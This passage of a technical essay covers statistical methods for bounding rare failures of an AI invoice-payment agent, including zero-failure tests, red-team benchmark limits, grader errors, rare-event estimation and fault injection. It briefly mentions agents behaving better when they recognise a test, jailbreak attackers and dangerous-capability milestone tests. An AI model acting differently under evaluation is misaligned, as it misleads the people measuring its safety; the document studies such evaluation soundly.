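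The best-known version of the argument concerns cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, start from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ask three questions. The same formulas apply to serious failures by the invoice agent:

| Question | Driving deaths | Serious invoice failures |
|---|---|---|
| Is the rate below the limit, given a test with no failures? | 275 million miles | 29,956 invoices |
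| What is the rate, to within 20%? | 8.8 billion miles | about 960,000 invoices |
| Is the rate 20% lower than people's? | 11 billion miles | about 620,000 invoices |

The last figure assumes that clerks make a serious error on exactly 1 in 5,000 invoices, and it gives an agent that is 20% better an 80% chance of showing it. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to answer the first question and about 500 to answer the third. Crashes of all kinds are common enough that their rate is much easier to test. The same fleet could show that this rate is no higher than the human rate by driving 1.6 million miles without a crash, which would take about a month.

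Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components. Accepting 50% here would cut the severe test from 8.2 years to 1.9, but an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass half the time.

These papers show how much testing each claim needs, and a deployer with more money or a faster simulator can support claims of lower failure rates. People often cite them as proof that testing can't support claims below some fixed rate, such as 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject that reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their own argument. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, similarly argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though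 unlikely to be practical in every case, so an organisation that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, its strictest level, but also acknowledges that very high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way.

Thirty million simulated runs of the invoice agent are expensive but possible. The main obstacle is establishing that the test environment and the grader are trustworthy. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that this becomes the main source of doubt once computing is cheap enough for very long tests.

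### What a result without failures is worth

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to the safety tests that AI developers publish. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model produces no harmful answer to any of them, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, or 1 in 174. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 would still have a 59% chance of passing all 520.

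An upper bound is always available, but it may leave the reader's opinion almost unchanged. Kaur measures this by comparing a model with harm rate p to one with half that rate. After n prompts without harm, the odds that the model is the worse of the two shrink by the factor

[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p ÷ 2)]ⁿ

Before testing a model on 520 prompts, someone might consider two failure rates equally likely. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, finding no harm reduces the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. For 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, that probability falls only to 44%, and for 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, to 49%.

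So N prompts without a failure can halve the odds that an agent has the worse rate only if that rate is above about 1.4 ÷ N. With 100,000 prompts, which Kaur takes as a practical ceiling, the rate must be above about 1 in 72,000. The invoice agent's severe limit is far below this. After 100,000 invoices without a severe failure, the probability that the agent is at the limit rather than at half of it would fall only from 50% to 49.9%. Using half the rate for the comparison makes little difference, because comparing the worse agent with a perfect one would only halve the number of tests needed.

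For common harms, the same calculation favours benchmarks. If the worse model does harm on 1% of prompts, it should produce about five harmful answers in 520. Seeing only one therefore points towards the safer model, and seeing none is stronger evidence still. If the worse model's rate is below about 1 in 750, seeing one harmful answer is stronger evidence than seeing none.

Comparing the failure rates of two models takes more data than setting a bound on the rate of one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% harm rate, a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 23%. None of the eight test sets that Kaur examined was large enough.

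Besides running more prompts, evaluators can get more evidence by choosing a test on which safe and unsafe systems behave more differently. Kaur gives the example of an expert team that can provoke harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team tries once and fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. The same reduction would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the team could also provoke harm from 90% of safe models, its failure would provide no evidence. A high attack success rate alone is therefore weak evidence that a test is good.

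These percentages are illustrative, and a deployer would have to measure its own. It could build a version of the invoice agent with a known fault, such as paying again after a lost confirmation, and see how often the test exposes it. This measurement will overstate how often the test catches the fault if the real agent recognises the test and behaves better during it. The deployer must also count an expert's 100 messages as one trial if each is adapted to the last reply.

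A stricter definition of failure can also make a modest test informative. For example, failures become more frequent if the deployer counts every payment the agent prepares with a wrong account number, including those a later check stops. But the resulting claim is about wrong account numbers, and the deployer still has to show what it implies about severe losses.

### Repeated runs of the same task

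The formulas assume independent trials, which agent benchmarks rarely provide. The protocol for the Princeton study's airline test calls for five runs of each of 26 tasks. Even if all 130 runs were independent, zero severe failures would only put an upper bound of about 2.3% on the failure rate. (The published violation figures fit 78 runs, which would give a bound of 3.8%.) At the other extreme, if every run of a task always ended the same way, the test would have only 26 independent results, and the bound would be 10.9%.

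A rough correction for cases in between divides the number of runs by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ measures how alike runs of one task are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With five runs and ρ = 0.5, 130 runs are worth about 43, and the bound is about 6.7%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a model of the clustering for a formal claim.

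Published results sometimes omit the numbers needed for the correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced an answer that graders judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but reported only how many prompts had a bad answer, not how many answers were bad. Readers therefore can't calculate how often a user would receive a harmful answer.

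The invoice agent's deployer could make the same mistake on a larger scale. Suppose it runs 1,000 archived invoices 30 times each and sees no serious failures in the 30,000 runs. If failures come from odd features of particular invoices, rerunning an invoice that passed adds no evidence, so the test supports an upper bound of 0.3%, 30 times the limit for serious failures. Testing a new invoice provides at least as much evidence about the failure rate as rerunning an old one, and usually more.

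Invoices from the same few days also have a lot in common, so running the serious test on three days of live traffic could miss failures, even though that is about the volume it needs. For example, if all 365 serious failures in a year fall on the day a bank changes its file format, three days picked at random have less than a 1% chance of including that day. If the deployer instead samples 29,956 invoices from the whole year's archive, about 82 will come from that day and about three of those will fail, provided the test environment reproduces that day's bank files. GS and colleagues follow the same principle in simulation by resetting everything and drawing a new starting state and new random disturbances for each trial.

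### Test tasks that differ from real ones

A bound on the failure rate applies to the mix of tasks in the test. Kaur compared the wording of two harmful-request benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. A harm rate measured on these benchmarks therefore shouldn't be read as the harm rate in ordinary use. They could still be good tests of deliberate misuse, since real attacks may also look nothing like ordinary queries.

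Adding test cases doesn't correct for a non-random sample. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) argue this for image recognition in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*. People who build image collections usually choose categories and then fill them with whatever pictures they can find. The result is not a random sample of what a camera will see, however many pictures they gather, so the usual error margins don't apply.

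Suppose the invoice agent makes serious errors only on bills with handwritten corrections, which make up 1% of real invoices but 0.1% of the test set. An agent exactly at its limit for serious errors then passes the zero-failure test 74% of the time instead of 5%. If the test set contains no such bills, the agent always passes, whether the deployer tests it on 30,000 invoices or 30 million.

Goldman and Tsotsos allow an exception that helps deployers. A hospital that keeps every X-ray it takes in a year can treat them as a random sample of its own X-rays, provided they don't change much from year to year. A company can use its invoice archive the same way, though few general-purpose agents have a comparable archive to be tested on. But the archive comes from one company, and Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that the same software can be far less reliable at one site than another. A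 vendor with 1,000 customers therefore can't rely on a test that uses one customer's invoices.

If the deployer expects the mix of invoices to change, it can add a margin by assuming that no kind of invoice will be more than c times as common in use as in the test. The failure rate in use is then at most c times the rate in the test, so the deployer needs c times as many trials. For c = 10, the serious tier needs about 300,000 invoices. The assumption has to cover every kind of invoice, including kinds that nobody has thought of. If a kind that occurs in use is missing from the test, the assumption is false for any value of c.

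### Graders that miss failures

Nobody can check 30 million payments by hand, so a program or another model has to grade them. Suppose the grader misses half of all severe failures. An agent at the severe limit of 1 in 10 million then appears to fail on 1 in 20 million. To rule out a true rate above the limit, the deployer has to rule out an apparent rate above half of it, and the test doubles from 30 million invoices to 60 million, or from 8.2 years of work to 16.4. If the grader detects a share d of failures, the rule becomes

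n ≈ 3 ÷ (p × d)

The deployer can estimate d by planting known failures among the test results. If the grader finds all of five planted failures, the deployer can claim with 95% confidence that the grader detects at least half of failures. To claim at least 90%, the deployer needs the grader to find all of 29 planted failures, which takes little work compared with testing on millions of invoices. But confidence in a claim that relies on both the grader's test and the agent's test can be as low as 90%, because each test has a 5% chance of misleading the deployer and the chance that at least one does can be as high as 10%.

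False alarms can make a good agent fail. If a grader wrongly reported a serious failure on 1 in 10,000 invoices, it would raise about three false alarms in the serious test, and a perfect agent would fail a zero-failure test 95% of the time. A clerk can easily correct this by reviewing the three flagged invoices, which takes a few minutes. Missed failures are harder to correct because nobody knows which of the other 29,953 invoices to check.

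Planted failures also cover only the kinds of failure the deployer thought of. If the agent reads a bill in Japanese yen as one in dollars, and the grader reads the same scan and makes the same mistake, both will judge the payment correct. For that kind of failure d is zero, and no number of tests is enough. The deployer can reduce this risk by grading against a separate record, such as the purchase order or the supplier's statement of what it was owed.

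## Can rare failures be estimated without waiting for them?

The deployer would learn almost nothing from most of the 30 million invoices in a test of the severe limit, because the agent would handle them correctly. Rare-event estimation makes failures more common during the test, then corrects the count to estimate their true probability. Structural engineers have used such methods for over two decades, but most of the work applying them to language models dates from 2025 and 2026.

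These methods are meant to estimate a failure rate, whereas a zero-failure test only puts an upper bound on it. To estimate a rate with a standard error of 10% of its value, plain sampling needs about 100 failures, which takes about 100 ÷ p trials if each trial fails with probability p. For a probability of one in a million, that is 100 million trials.

### Importance sampling

The simplest method is to change the mix of test cases. Suppose again that the invoice agent makes serious errors only on bills with handwritten corrections, which are 1% of all bills, and that it fails on 1 in 100 of those. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so measuring it to within 10% would take about a million randomly chosen invoices. If the deployer tests only bills with handwritten corrections, 9,900 are enough. The deployer then multiplies the failure rate on those bills, about 1 in 100, by their share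 in ordinary use, 0.01, to get the overall rate.

Statisticians call this importance sampling, and it also works for the agent's own random choices. Suppose one kind of severe loss requires two mistakes in the same run. The model drops a decimal point with probability 1 in 10,000, and then overlooks the mismatch with the purchase order with probability 1 in 100. Together they have a probability of one in a million. The deployer can estimate it in four steps:

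1. Build a modified agent that makes each mistake 1 time in 10, so that 1 run in 100 ends in a loss.
2. Run the modified agent and record the losses.
3. Give each loss a weight, which is its probability under the real agent divided by its probability under the modified one. Here that is (0.0001 ÷ 0.1) × (0.01 ÷ 0.1) = 0.0001.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the number of runs.

In 10,000 runs, the modified agent produces about 100 losses. Weighting each loss by 0.0001 gives an estimated loss rate of 100 × 0.0001 ÷ 10,000, or one in a million. The standard error is about 10% of the estimate, the same as for 100 million runs of the unmodified agent.

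A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the weight of a whole output is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. Different failures then usually have different weights, which makes the estimate less precise. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error:

(relative error)² = (1 ÷ N) × [(1 − r) ÷ r + D ÷ r]

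Here N is the number of runs, r is the modified agent's failure rate, and D measures how unevenly the modification raises the probability of different failures. In the decimal-point example, r is 1 in 100 and D is zero, so 9,900 runs give an error of 10%. If D were 9, the deployer would need about 100,000 runs for the same error.

### Failures that the modified agent never makes

Suppose the real agent can also cause a severe loss by reading a bill in yen as one in dollars, again with probability one in a million, but the modified agent never makes this mistake. The true rate is then two in a million, but the test still gives one in a million. Testers can't tell from the data that half the risk is missing, because all the recorded losses have the same weight and repeated tests agree to within about 10%.

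A modified agent that can misread yen hardly helps if it does so less often than the real one, say once in 100 million runs. Each such loss then has a weight of 100. The estimate is correct on average, but only because one test in 10,000 gives about 1 in 100, while the others give about one in a million. A deployer that runs one test will almost certainly get the low figure. Statisticians often check for uneven weights by calculating an effective sample size, but Yang and colleagues warn that it can look adequate even when whole groups of failures remain unseen.

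Liu, Didier and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), using two existing methods that steer sampling towards a chosen event. When set up to find highly toxic stories by a small language model, both methods gave estimates within 8% of the true rate. The researchers then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples. The true rate of the wider event was 2.9 in 10,000, but the methods estimated 1.1 and 1.2, about 60% too low. The invoice agent's deployer would face the same problem if it added break-ins to the severe class and reused old samples.

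Failures that the test misses always lower the estimate. A large overestimate is much less likely, because an estimate that is correct or too low on average can exceed 20 times the true rate at most 5% of the time. If a test put severe losses at 1 in 100,000 invoices, the deployer could conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 1 in 2 million, five times the limit. Importance sampling can thus show with fairly few test runs that an agent breaks a limit, but a low estimate is much weaker evidence that the agent meets one.

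### Splitting a failure into stages

Splitting leaves the agent unchanged and devotes more of the test to runs that are already going wrong. The deployer needs a score for how close a run is to failure, such as how far a planned payment exceeds the purchase order. The deployer starts 1,000 runs, keeps the 100 with the highest scores, and copies those until there are 1,000 again. Each copy continues from the point the original run had reached, with fresh randomness. The deployer then repeats the process with a higher score threshold.

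The failure probability is the product of the shares that pass each stage. With six stages and a 10% chance of passing each, it is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, from only 6,000 samples. In the ideal case, where the samples at every stage are independent, the relative error is

√(6 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 1,000)) ≈ 23%

Plain sampling with 6,000 runs would have a 0.6% chance of finding a failure. In practice the error is larger than 23%, because copies of the same run share a history. Subset simulation applies the same multiplication to complete cases, such as invoices. It makes small random changes to the cases that passed a stage and keeps a change only if the case still passes.

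How well splitting works depends heavily on the score. An overpayment can grow from $10 to $100,000, so runs can get visibly closer to a severe overpayment. A payment to the wrong account may have no warning signs. If the agent looks safe until it types the wrong account number, splitting will discard that run early or gain nothing by copying it.

Liu and colleagues applied splitting to text. Their method pauses a batch of unfinished outputs at set points, groups similar ones, and gives each group about the same number of continuations. Each continuation carries part of its group's probability, so rare groups are sampled more heavily without gaining weight in the estimate. They prove that the estimate is correct on average however the outputs are grouped. Because every token comes from the original model, a deployer can reuse the samples after changing the definition of failure. In the toxicity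 test above, the best version's estimate for the wider event was about 1% off.

The gains in precision were modest. With the best groupings, the method needed about half as many samples as plain sampling for the same precision, but with random groups it needed more than five times as many. For one story opening, about a million plain samples from TinyStories-33M, a model with 33 million parameters, gave a reference rate of 1.24 toxic continuations per 100,000. That rate is uncertain by about 28% because it rests on about 13 toxic stories. Liu and colleagues then ran 40 tests of 14,336 samples each. With the best groupings, the average estimate was within 5% of the reference rate, but the standard deviation across tests was about 1.6 times that rate.

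The same method estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to prompts in three categories. The reference rates were 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%, and the estimates were off by 14%, 16% and 26%. At the two higher rates, plain sampling with the same 1,024 outputs would have been about as precise.

### Rare inputs

A model can fail because of an unusual input or because of an unlucky choice on an ordinary one. Wu and Hilton (2025) studied the first case. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes the benchmark they set for later work. The task is to estimate how often random inputs make a particular token the model's top-ranked output. The models have one, two or four layers, and the true rates range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. To estimate those rates, Wu and Hilton ran 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight types of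 text. A one-in-a-billion token turns up only about four times in such a sample, so even the reference rates are rough for the rarest tokens.

Wu and Hilton's importance sampling methods search for inputs that make the model produce the target token. For the rarest tokens they often find none and give an estimate of zero, which a deployer could mistake for safety. Another of their methods uses activations, the numbers inside the model just before it chooses a token. It splits each input's activations into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then recombines parts from different inputs, so 1,000 inputs give a million combinations. The method assumes the two parts are independent, which they aren't, and it tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest events.

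Parulekar and Liu used splitting on the activations instead. Their score is the gap between the model's rating of the target token and its highest rating of any other token. The estimates centred closer to the truth but varied more from token to token, and some were far too low. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting did better on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate. The second case applies to a deployer checking a severe limit, since an overestimate means extra work and an underestimate could cost over $100,000.

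Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, applied subset simulation to a more realistic problem. They considered a hypothetical population of users, a small share of whom try to get around a model's safety training, and estimated the probability that a turn of conversation, taken across all users, violates the safety policy. They worked with the activations of Llama-Guard-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that judges whether conversations are safe. When at least 1 user in 1,000 was an attacker, the average error was 2.6%. But the reference rates were uncertain by 27.9%, so the test can't confirm an error that small.

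SCARCE also needs examples of the failure. It first estimates how often a conversation's activations fall in a region typical of successful attacks, then applies a correction:

failure rate = rate of landing in the region × precision ÷ recall

Precision is the share of conversations in the region that are real failures, and recall is the share of real failures that fall in the region. If 1 in 1,000 conversations falls in the region, with 50% precision and 25% recall, the failure rate is 1 in 500. A deployer whose agent has never had a severe failure has no cases from which to measure recall. The paper's statistical guarantee also helps little, because it limits how far the estimate can exceed the true rate, while a deployer worries more about an estimate that is too low.

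### Rare outputs from ordinary inputs

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, asked how often a model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. They used TinyStories-8M, which has 8 million parameters, and generated continuations of 100 tokens. Their method repeatedly cuts a story at a random point, uses the model to rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version according to a rule that favours difficult text. It then weights the results to correct for that bias.

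With about 400 million tokens, the method found outputs orders of magnitude rarer than plain sampling did with the same budget. Dorman and colleagues had no independent rates to check their estimates against for the rarest outputs, and some of those estimates changed by nearly 100% between the first half of each run and the full run. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known rates, it produced no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

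It did reveal a kind of failure that few people would have thought to list. Some of the least readable stories repeated one syllable more than 50 times, and the model assigned a fairly high probability to this nonsense.

Yang and colleagues train the modified model instead of designing it by hand. They adjust a copy of the original so that it produces the event more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original's token probabilities. Because the event is too rare to learn from directly, they use a more common signal associated with it. For example, if the event were an agent gaining extra permissions and deleting data, the signal could be the probability of writing a delete command.

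They tested this on 319 events, with rates as low as one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2.6 billion). Most events were the appearance of a particular token, because the model's own probabilities then give the true rate to within about 1%. The table shows how many samples GPT-2 needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth:

| Event | True rate | Plain samples | Samples after training | Saving in computation, including training |
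|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token in an output of 50 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
| One token in an output of 10 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | about 1,750 times |
| Three tokens in a set order, output of 10 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three tokens in any order, output of 10 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| Three more common tokens in a set order, output of 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 29,000 | 256 | 0.4 times (a loss) |

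These are the best results so far for very rare events with known rates. They also show that the savings shrink when an event requires several things to happen, as most severe payment errors do. For events with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, training is not worthwhile. Yang and colleagues had an unusually good signal because they could raise the probability of the exact token they were looking for. In preliminary tests with looser signals, the estimation errors were larger.

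An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is useful if the agent's failure rate is far from its limit. The invoice agent's limit for severe failures is 1 in 10 million, so its deployer would want an estimate below 1 in 100 million to leave some margin.

### Forecasting from the worst test cases

Jones and colleagues used a different approach, which extrapolates from the riskiest queries in a test. For each query they measure the probability that the model produces the harmful output, even if it never does so in the test. They then take the ten highest probabilities and fit a line to

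log(1 ÷ n) = a × ψ + b, where ψ = −log(−log p)

Here p is a threshold probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to study extremes such as record floods. It implies that the exponent of p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 test invoices has a failure probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The exponent shrinks by a quarter when the number of invoices grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a failure probability of 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 1 in 32,000, and the riskiest of 100,000 will have one of about 1 in 2,400.

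Jones and colleagues tested this on two Claude models and their untuned base versions, with requests for instructions on 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts were far off. The forecasts underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries.

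The largest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude, equivalent to forecasting from 10,000 test invoices to 10 million. But the test queries came from the same source as the later ones, so the results don't show what happens when the mix of queries changes. For example, a trend fitted to the riskiest handwritten invoices can't predict the effect of a new file format.

The deployer would also have to measure very small probabilities for single invoices. In most of their tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence directly from the model's token probabilities. But an agent can make the same wrong payment through many different sequences of actions, so the deployer would have to run the agent on each invoice many times. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a way to estimate these probabilities with fewer runs.

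### Tasks with several milestones

Developers who test whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring its own servers, sometimes divide the task into milestones. They start the agent from a prepared state at each milestone and check whether it reaches the next. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows what developers can conclude if the agent fails every time.

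The analysis used a published record in which two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten trials at each of four milestones. It calculated how many attempts a model could make in use before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. At 97.5% confidence, the limit is 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, and a computer-assisted proof raises this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the limit is only 10.

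To see why, suppose the agent has an 8.8% chance of success at every milestone. It would still fail all 40 trials 2.5% of the time, so the trials don't rule out this rate at 97.5% confidence. If a failure resets the task, the agent needs four successes in a row, which has a probability of about 1 in 16,600. Such a streak could begin at only 166 points in 169 attempts, so the total chance stays below 1%. If progress is permanent, any four successes are enough, and the agent would almost certainly get them within 169 attempts. A developer must therefore check what survives a failure, including any files or notes the agent can leave for itself.

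The result assumes that the chance of passing each milestone in use, whatever has happened before, is no higher than it was from the prepared state. The trials don't test this assumption. Suppose 8.8% of users give the agent an administrator's password, which lets it pass every milestone, and the agent passes none without it. Each milestone alone has an 8.8% pass rate, but an agent that passes the first will pass the rest, so the whole task also has an 8.8% pass rate. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also note that the bound doesn't cover shortcuts between milestones or agents that improve with practice, and they cite earlier work in which milestone tests understated success on complete tasks.

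By the same reasoning, the invoice agent would need suspiciously few tests. Suppose a severe loss requires four mistakes in a row, and the agent avoids each mistake in 42 prepared tests. Those 168 tests would support the limit of 1 in 10 million at 95% confidence, whereas testing on whole invoices would take 30 million of them. Now suppose that 1% of bills are in yen, and that these cause all four mistakes. The true rate of severe loss is then 1 in 100, which is 100,000 times the limit, yet the agent would still pass all 168 tests about 18% of the time. This is a common-cause failure, the same problem that makes a second model unreliable as a checker.

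Splitting largely avoids this problem because its later stages start from states that the agent actually reached. If yen bills cause the first mistake, the second stage will include yen bills. However, the deployer must find some runs that pass each stage, which milestone tests don't require.

### Long runs with tools

None of these studies measured the failure rate of an agent that uses tools over many steps. Dorman and colleagues used outputs of 100 tokens, and Yang and colleagues used at most 50. An agent run of 50 actions could easily contain 10,000 tokens.

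Length is a serious problem for importance sampling because the per-token ratios multiply. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the unevenness D is about 0.65 after 50 tokens and about 22,000 after 1,000. By 10,000 tokens, no budget would be large enough. The deployer can avoid this by modifying only the few decisions that matter, as in the decimal-point example, but it has to know which ones those are.

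After the same sequence of actions, the bank's test interface responds the same way to the real agent and the modified one, so the probabilities of its responses cancel out of the weight. If the deployer knows how often a tool failure happens in use, it can also cause that failure on purpose, as in the earlier estimate of double payments after lost confirmations.

To use splitting, the deployer must be able to save a run partway through and restart it from that point many times. The saved state must include the agent's memory, the mailbox, the ledger and the clock. This is practical in a self-contained test environment, but not with a live bank account.

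A deployer that rents its model can't retrain a copy, as Yang and colleagues do, unless the vendor allows it, and may not have access to activations or token probabilities. Splitting with a score taken from the ledger doesn't require any of these, and neither does Dorman and colleagues' basic method, which uses only the model's outputs.

Most of these methods also estimate the failure probability for one fixed input. An estimate for one invoice is of little use to a deployer that handles 10,000 different ones a day. The deployer could sort its archived invoices by type, test unusual types more heavily, and weight each type's result by how common that type is. This is probably the most useful technique for deployers today, since it requires no access to the model. They should still test some invoices of every type, including those they consider safe, because the estimate would omit any failures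 in an untested type.

The deployer can test any of these methods on serious losses before relying on it for severe ones. Plain testing on a million invoices would measure a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 10%. If splitting gives a similar figure from far fewer runs, the deployer has some reason to trust its score for that type of error. Severe losses may happen in other ways, so this check doesn't fully apply to them. But every failure found is also an example of how the real agent can go wrong, and the deployer can fix it even if the estimate of its rate is poor.

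## What can stress tests and attacks show about the worst case?

In a stress test, testers look for conditions that make the agent fail. One double payment disproves the claim that the invoice agent never pays a bill twice, provided the testers can reproduce it and rule out a mistake in the test environment. But because the testers chose the conditions and didn't sample ordinary use, three double payments in ten runs don't mean that the agent pays 30% of ordinary bills twice.

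A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the failure may not exist or the search may have missed it. Suppose the deployer thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent has a particular kind of fault. If the search would detect such a fault 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to 9%. If it would detect the fault only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to 47%. Kaur's measure of a test's value relies on the same kind of comparison.

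The deployer can test how well a search finds faults by planting some, as it does to test a grader. If the search finds 18 of 20 planted faults, the deployer can claim with 95% confidence that the search finds at least about 72% of faults like the planted ones.

### Injecting faults

Some faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out, so testers cause them on purpose:

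1. List what can go wrong between the agent and its tools, such as a lost confirmation, a late reply or a wrong value.
2. Place a program between the agent and a tool that can block or alter messages.
3. Trigger one fault at a chosen point in a task.
4. Compare the tool's own records with the agent's, and with a run of the same task without the fault.

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested harnesses this way, replaying 96 saved model responses while interrupting actions such as updating a support ticket. In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, simple harnesses carried out the action again 117 times. A fuller harness never repeated an action. It gave each action a permanent identifier so the ticket system could ignore repeats, and it checked that system's records after a crash.

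When Xu switched off the check after crashes, the harness still never repeated an action, but after each of the 100 crashes it was unclear whether the action had happened. An invoice agent with this harness would avoid paying twice but might leave a supplier unpaid. With the full set of safeguards, the harness ran at about a seventh of the simplest one's speed, which is probably fast enough for an agent that handles seven invoices a minute. Because Xu replayed saved responses, the trials don't show what a live model would do after losing a confirmation. It might create a new payment request with a new identifier, and the bank would accept it.

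*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) tested live models with a mix of faults based on incident reports from 1,774 public software projects that connect agents to tools. In 450 runs with this mix, the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger a share of its score than one with 20 billion. Between 88% and 97% of runs still finished, depending on the setup, so a deployer who monitored only completion would have missed most of the drop in scores.

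The drop in score does not predict performance in ordinary use. Incident reports show which faults people complain about rather than how often tools fail, and about 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent. No fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs, in some cases because the agent never called a tool. Testers have to check that a fault occurred before they count a run as a pass.

Fault injection can also reveal whether an agent checks its tools' reports. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injected four kinds of fault across 1,191 runs. For example, it blocked changes to flight bookings while the tool reported success, a problem the agent could discover by reading the booking again. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and also saw evidence against it. In 27 of these, the evidence arrived only after the agent had first used the information, so only 17 support the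 claim that the agent disregarded evidence it already had. An agent that looks too late needs a rule to check earlier, such as reading the bank's records before it marks a bill as paid, while an agent that ignores what it sees needs a different model or a check outside the model.

### Varying the scenario

Testers can also change details that shouldn't affect the result, which software engineers call metamorphic testing. The invoice agent might receive the same $900 bill as a scan, as a photo, with the date in another format, or with an irrelevant note attached. The ledger should look the same every time. This saves work because testers don't need a separate correct answer for each version. However, if a bill is in yen and the agent reads it as dollars in every version, the results will agree but all be wrong.

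*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) stress-tested agents that schedule meetings, book travel, handle support requests and process orders. The pass rate of Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when the test reworded requests and added distracting details and corrections partway through. Those percentages are consistent with 5 and 19 failures in 160 runs each.

Varied scenarios can also put the agent in situations where harm is possible. For *OpenAgentSafety*, Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025) wrote 80 tasks by hand and used a language model to vary the people and social circumstances, producing 356 tasks. Seven models behaved unsafely in 49% to 73% of the tasks in which they reached the point where harm was possible. In 35% to 49% of tasks they never reached it, often because they couldn't log in or navigate a website. If testers counted those runs as safe, a more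 capable model could look less safe simply because it got further.

In the same study, a language model sometimes judged a run safe when a program that inspected the files and databases found actual harm. This happened in 6% to 15% of tasks, depending on the model tested. The invoice agent's testers should therefore grade runs by checking the ledger wherever they can.

Testers can't try every variation, so they need a way to choose which ones to test. If ten details of a bill can each take three values, there are 59,049 combinations.

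### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing uses the results of earlier runs to decide what to try next. Researchers developed it for aircraft and later applied it to cars. It works as follows:

1. Testers build a simulator that contains the system and its surroundings, with a probability for each disturbance, such as a turn by another aircraft.
2. A search program chooses the disturbances at each step of a run.
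3. The run gets a score, which is higher if the system fails or nearly fails and if the disturbances are probable.
4. The program returns more often to choices that led to high scores, while still trying new ones.

The score is roughly

sum of log(probability of each disturbance) + bonus for a failure, or − miss distance if there is none

Without the probabilities, the search could succeed by finding implausible cases, such as a bill with ten unlikely defects. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes a version of the score that also favours severe failures. That version would suit an agent whose errors cost anywhere from $10 to more than $100,000.

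*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applies its method to a prototype system that tells pilots how to avoid a collision. The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft. For the other 82, the researchers could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed one. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found no near collisions.

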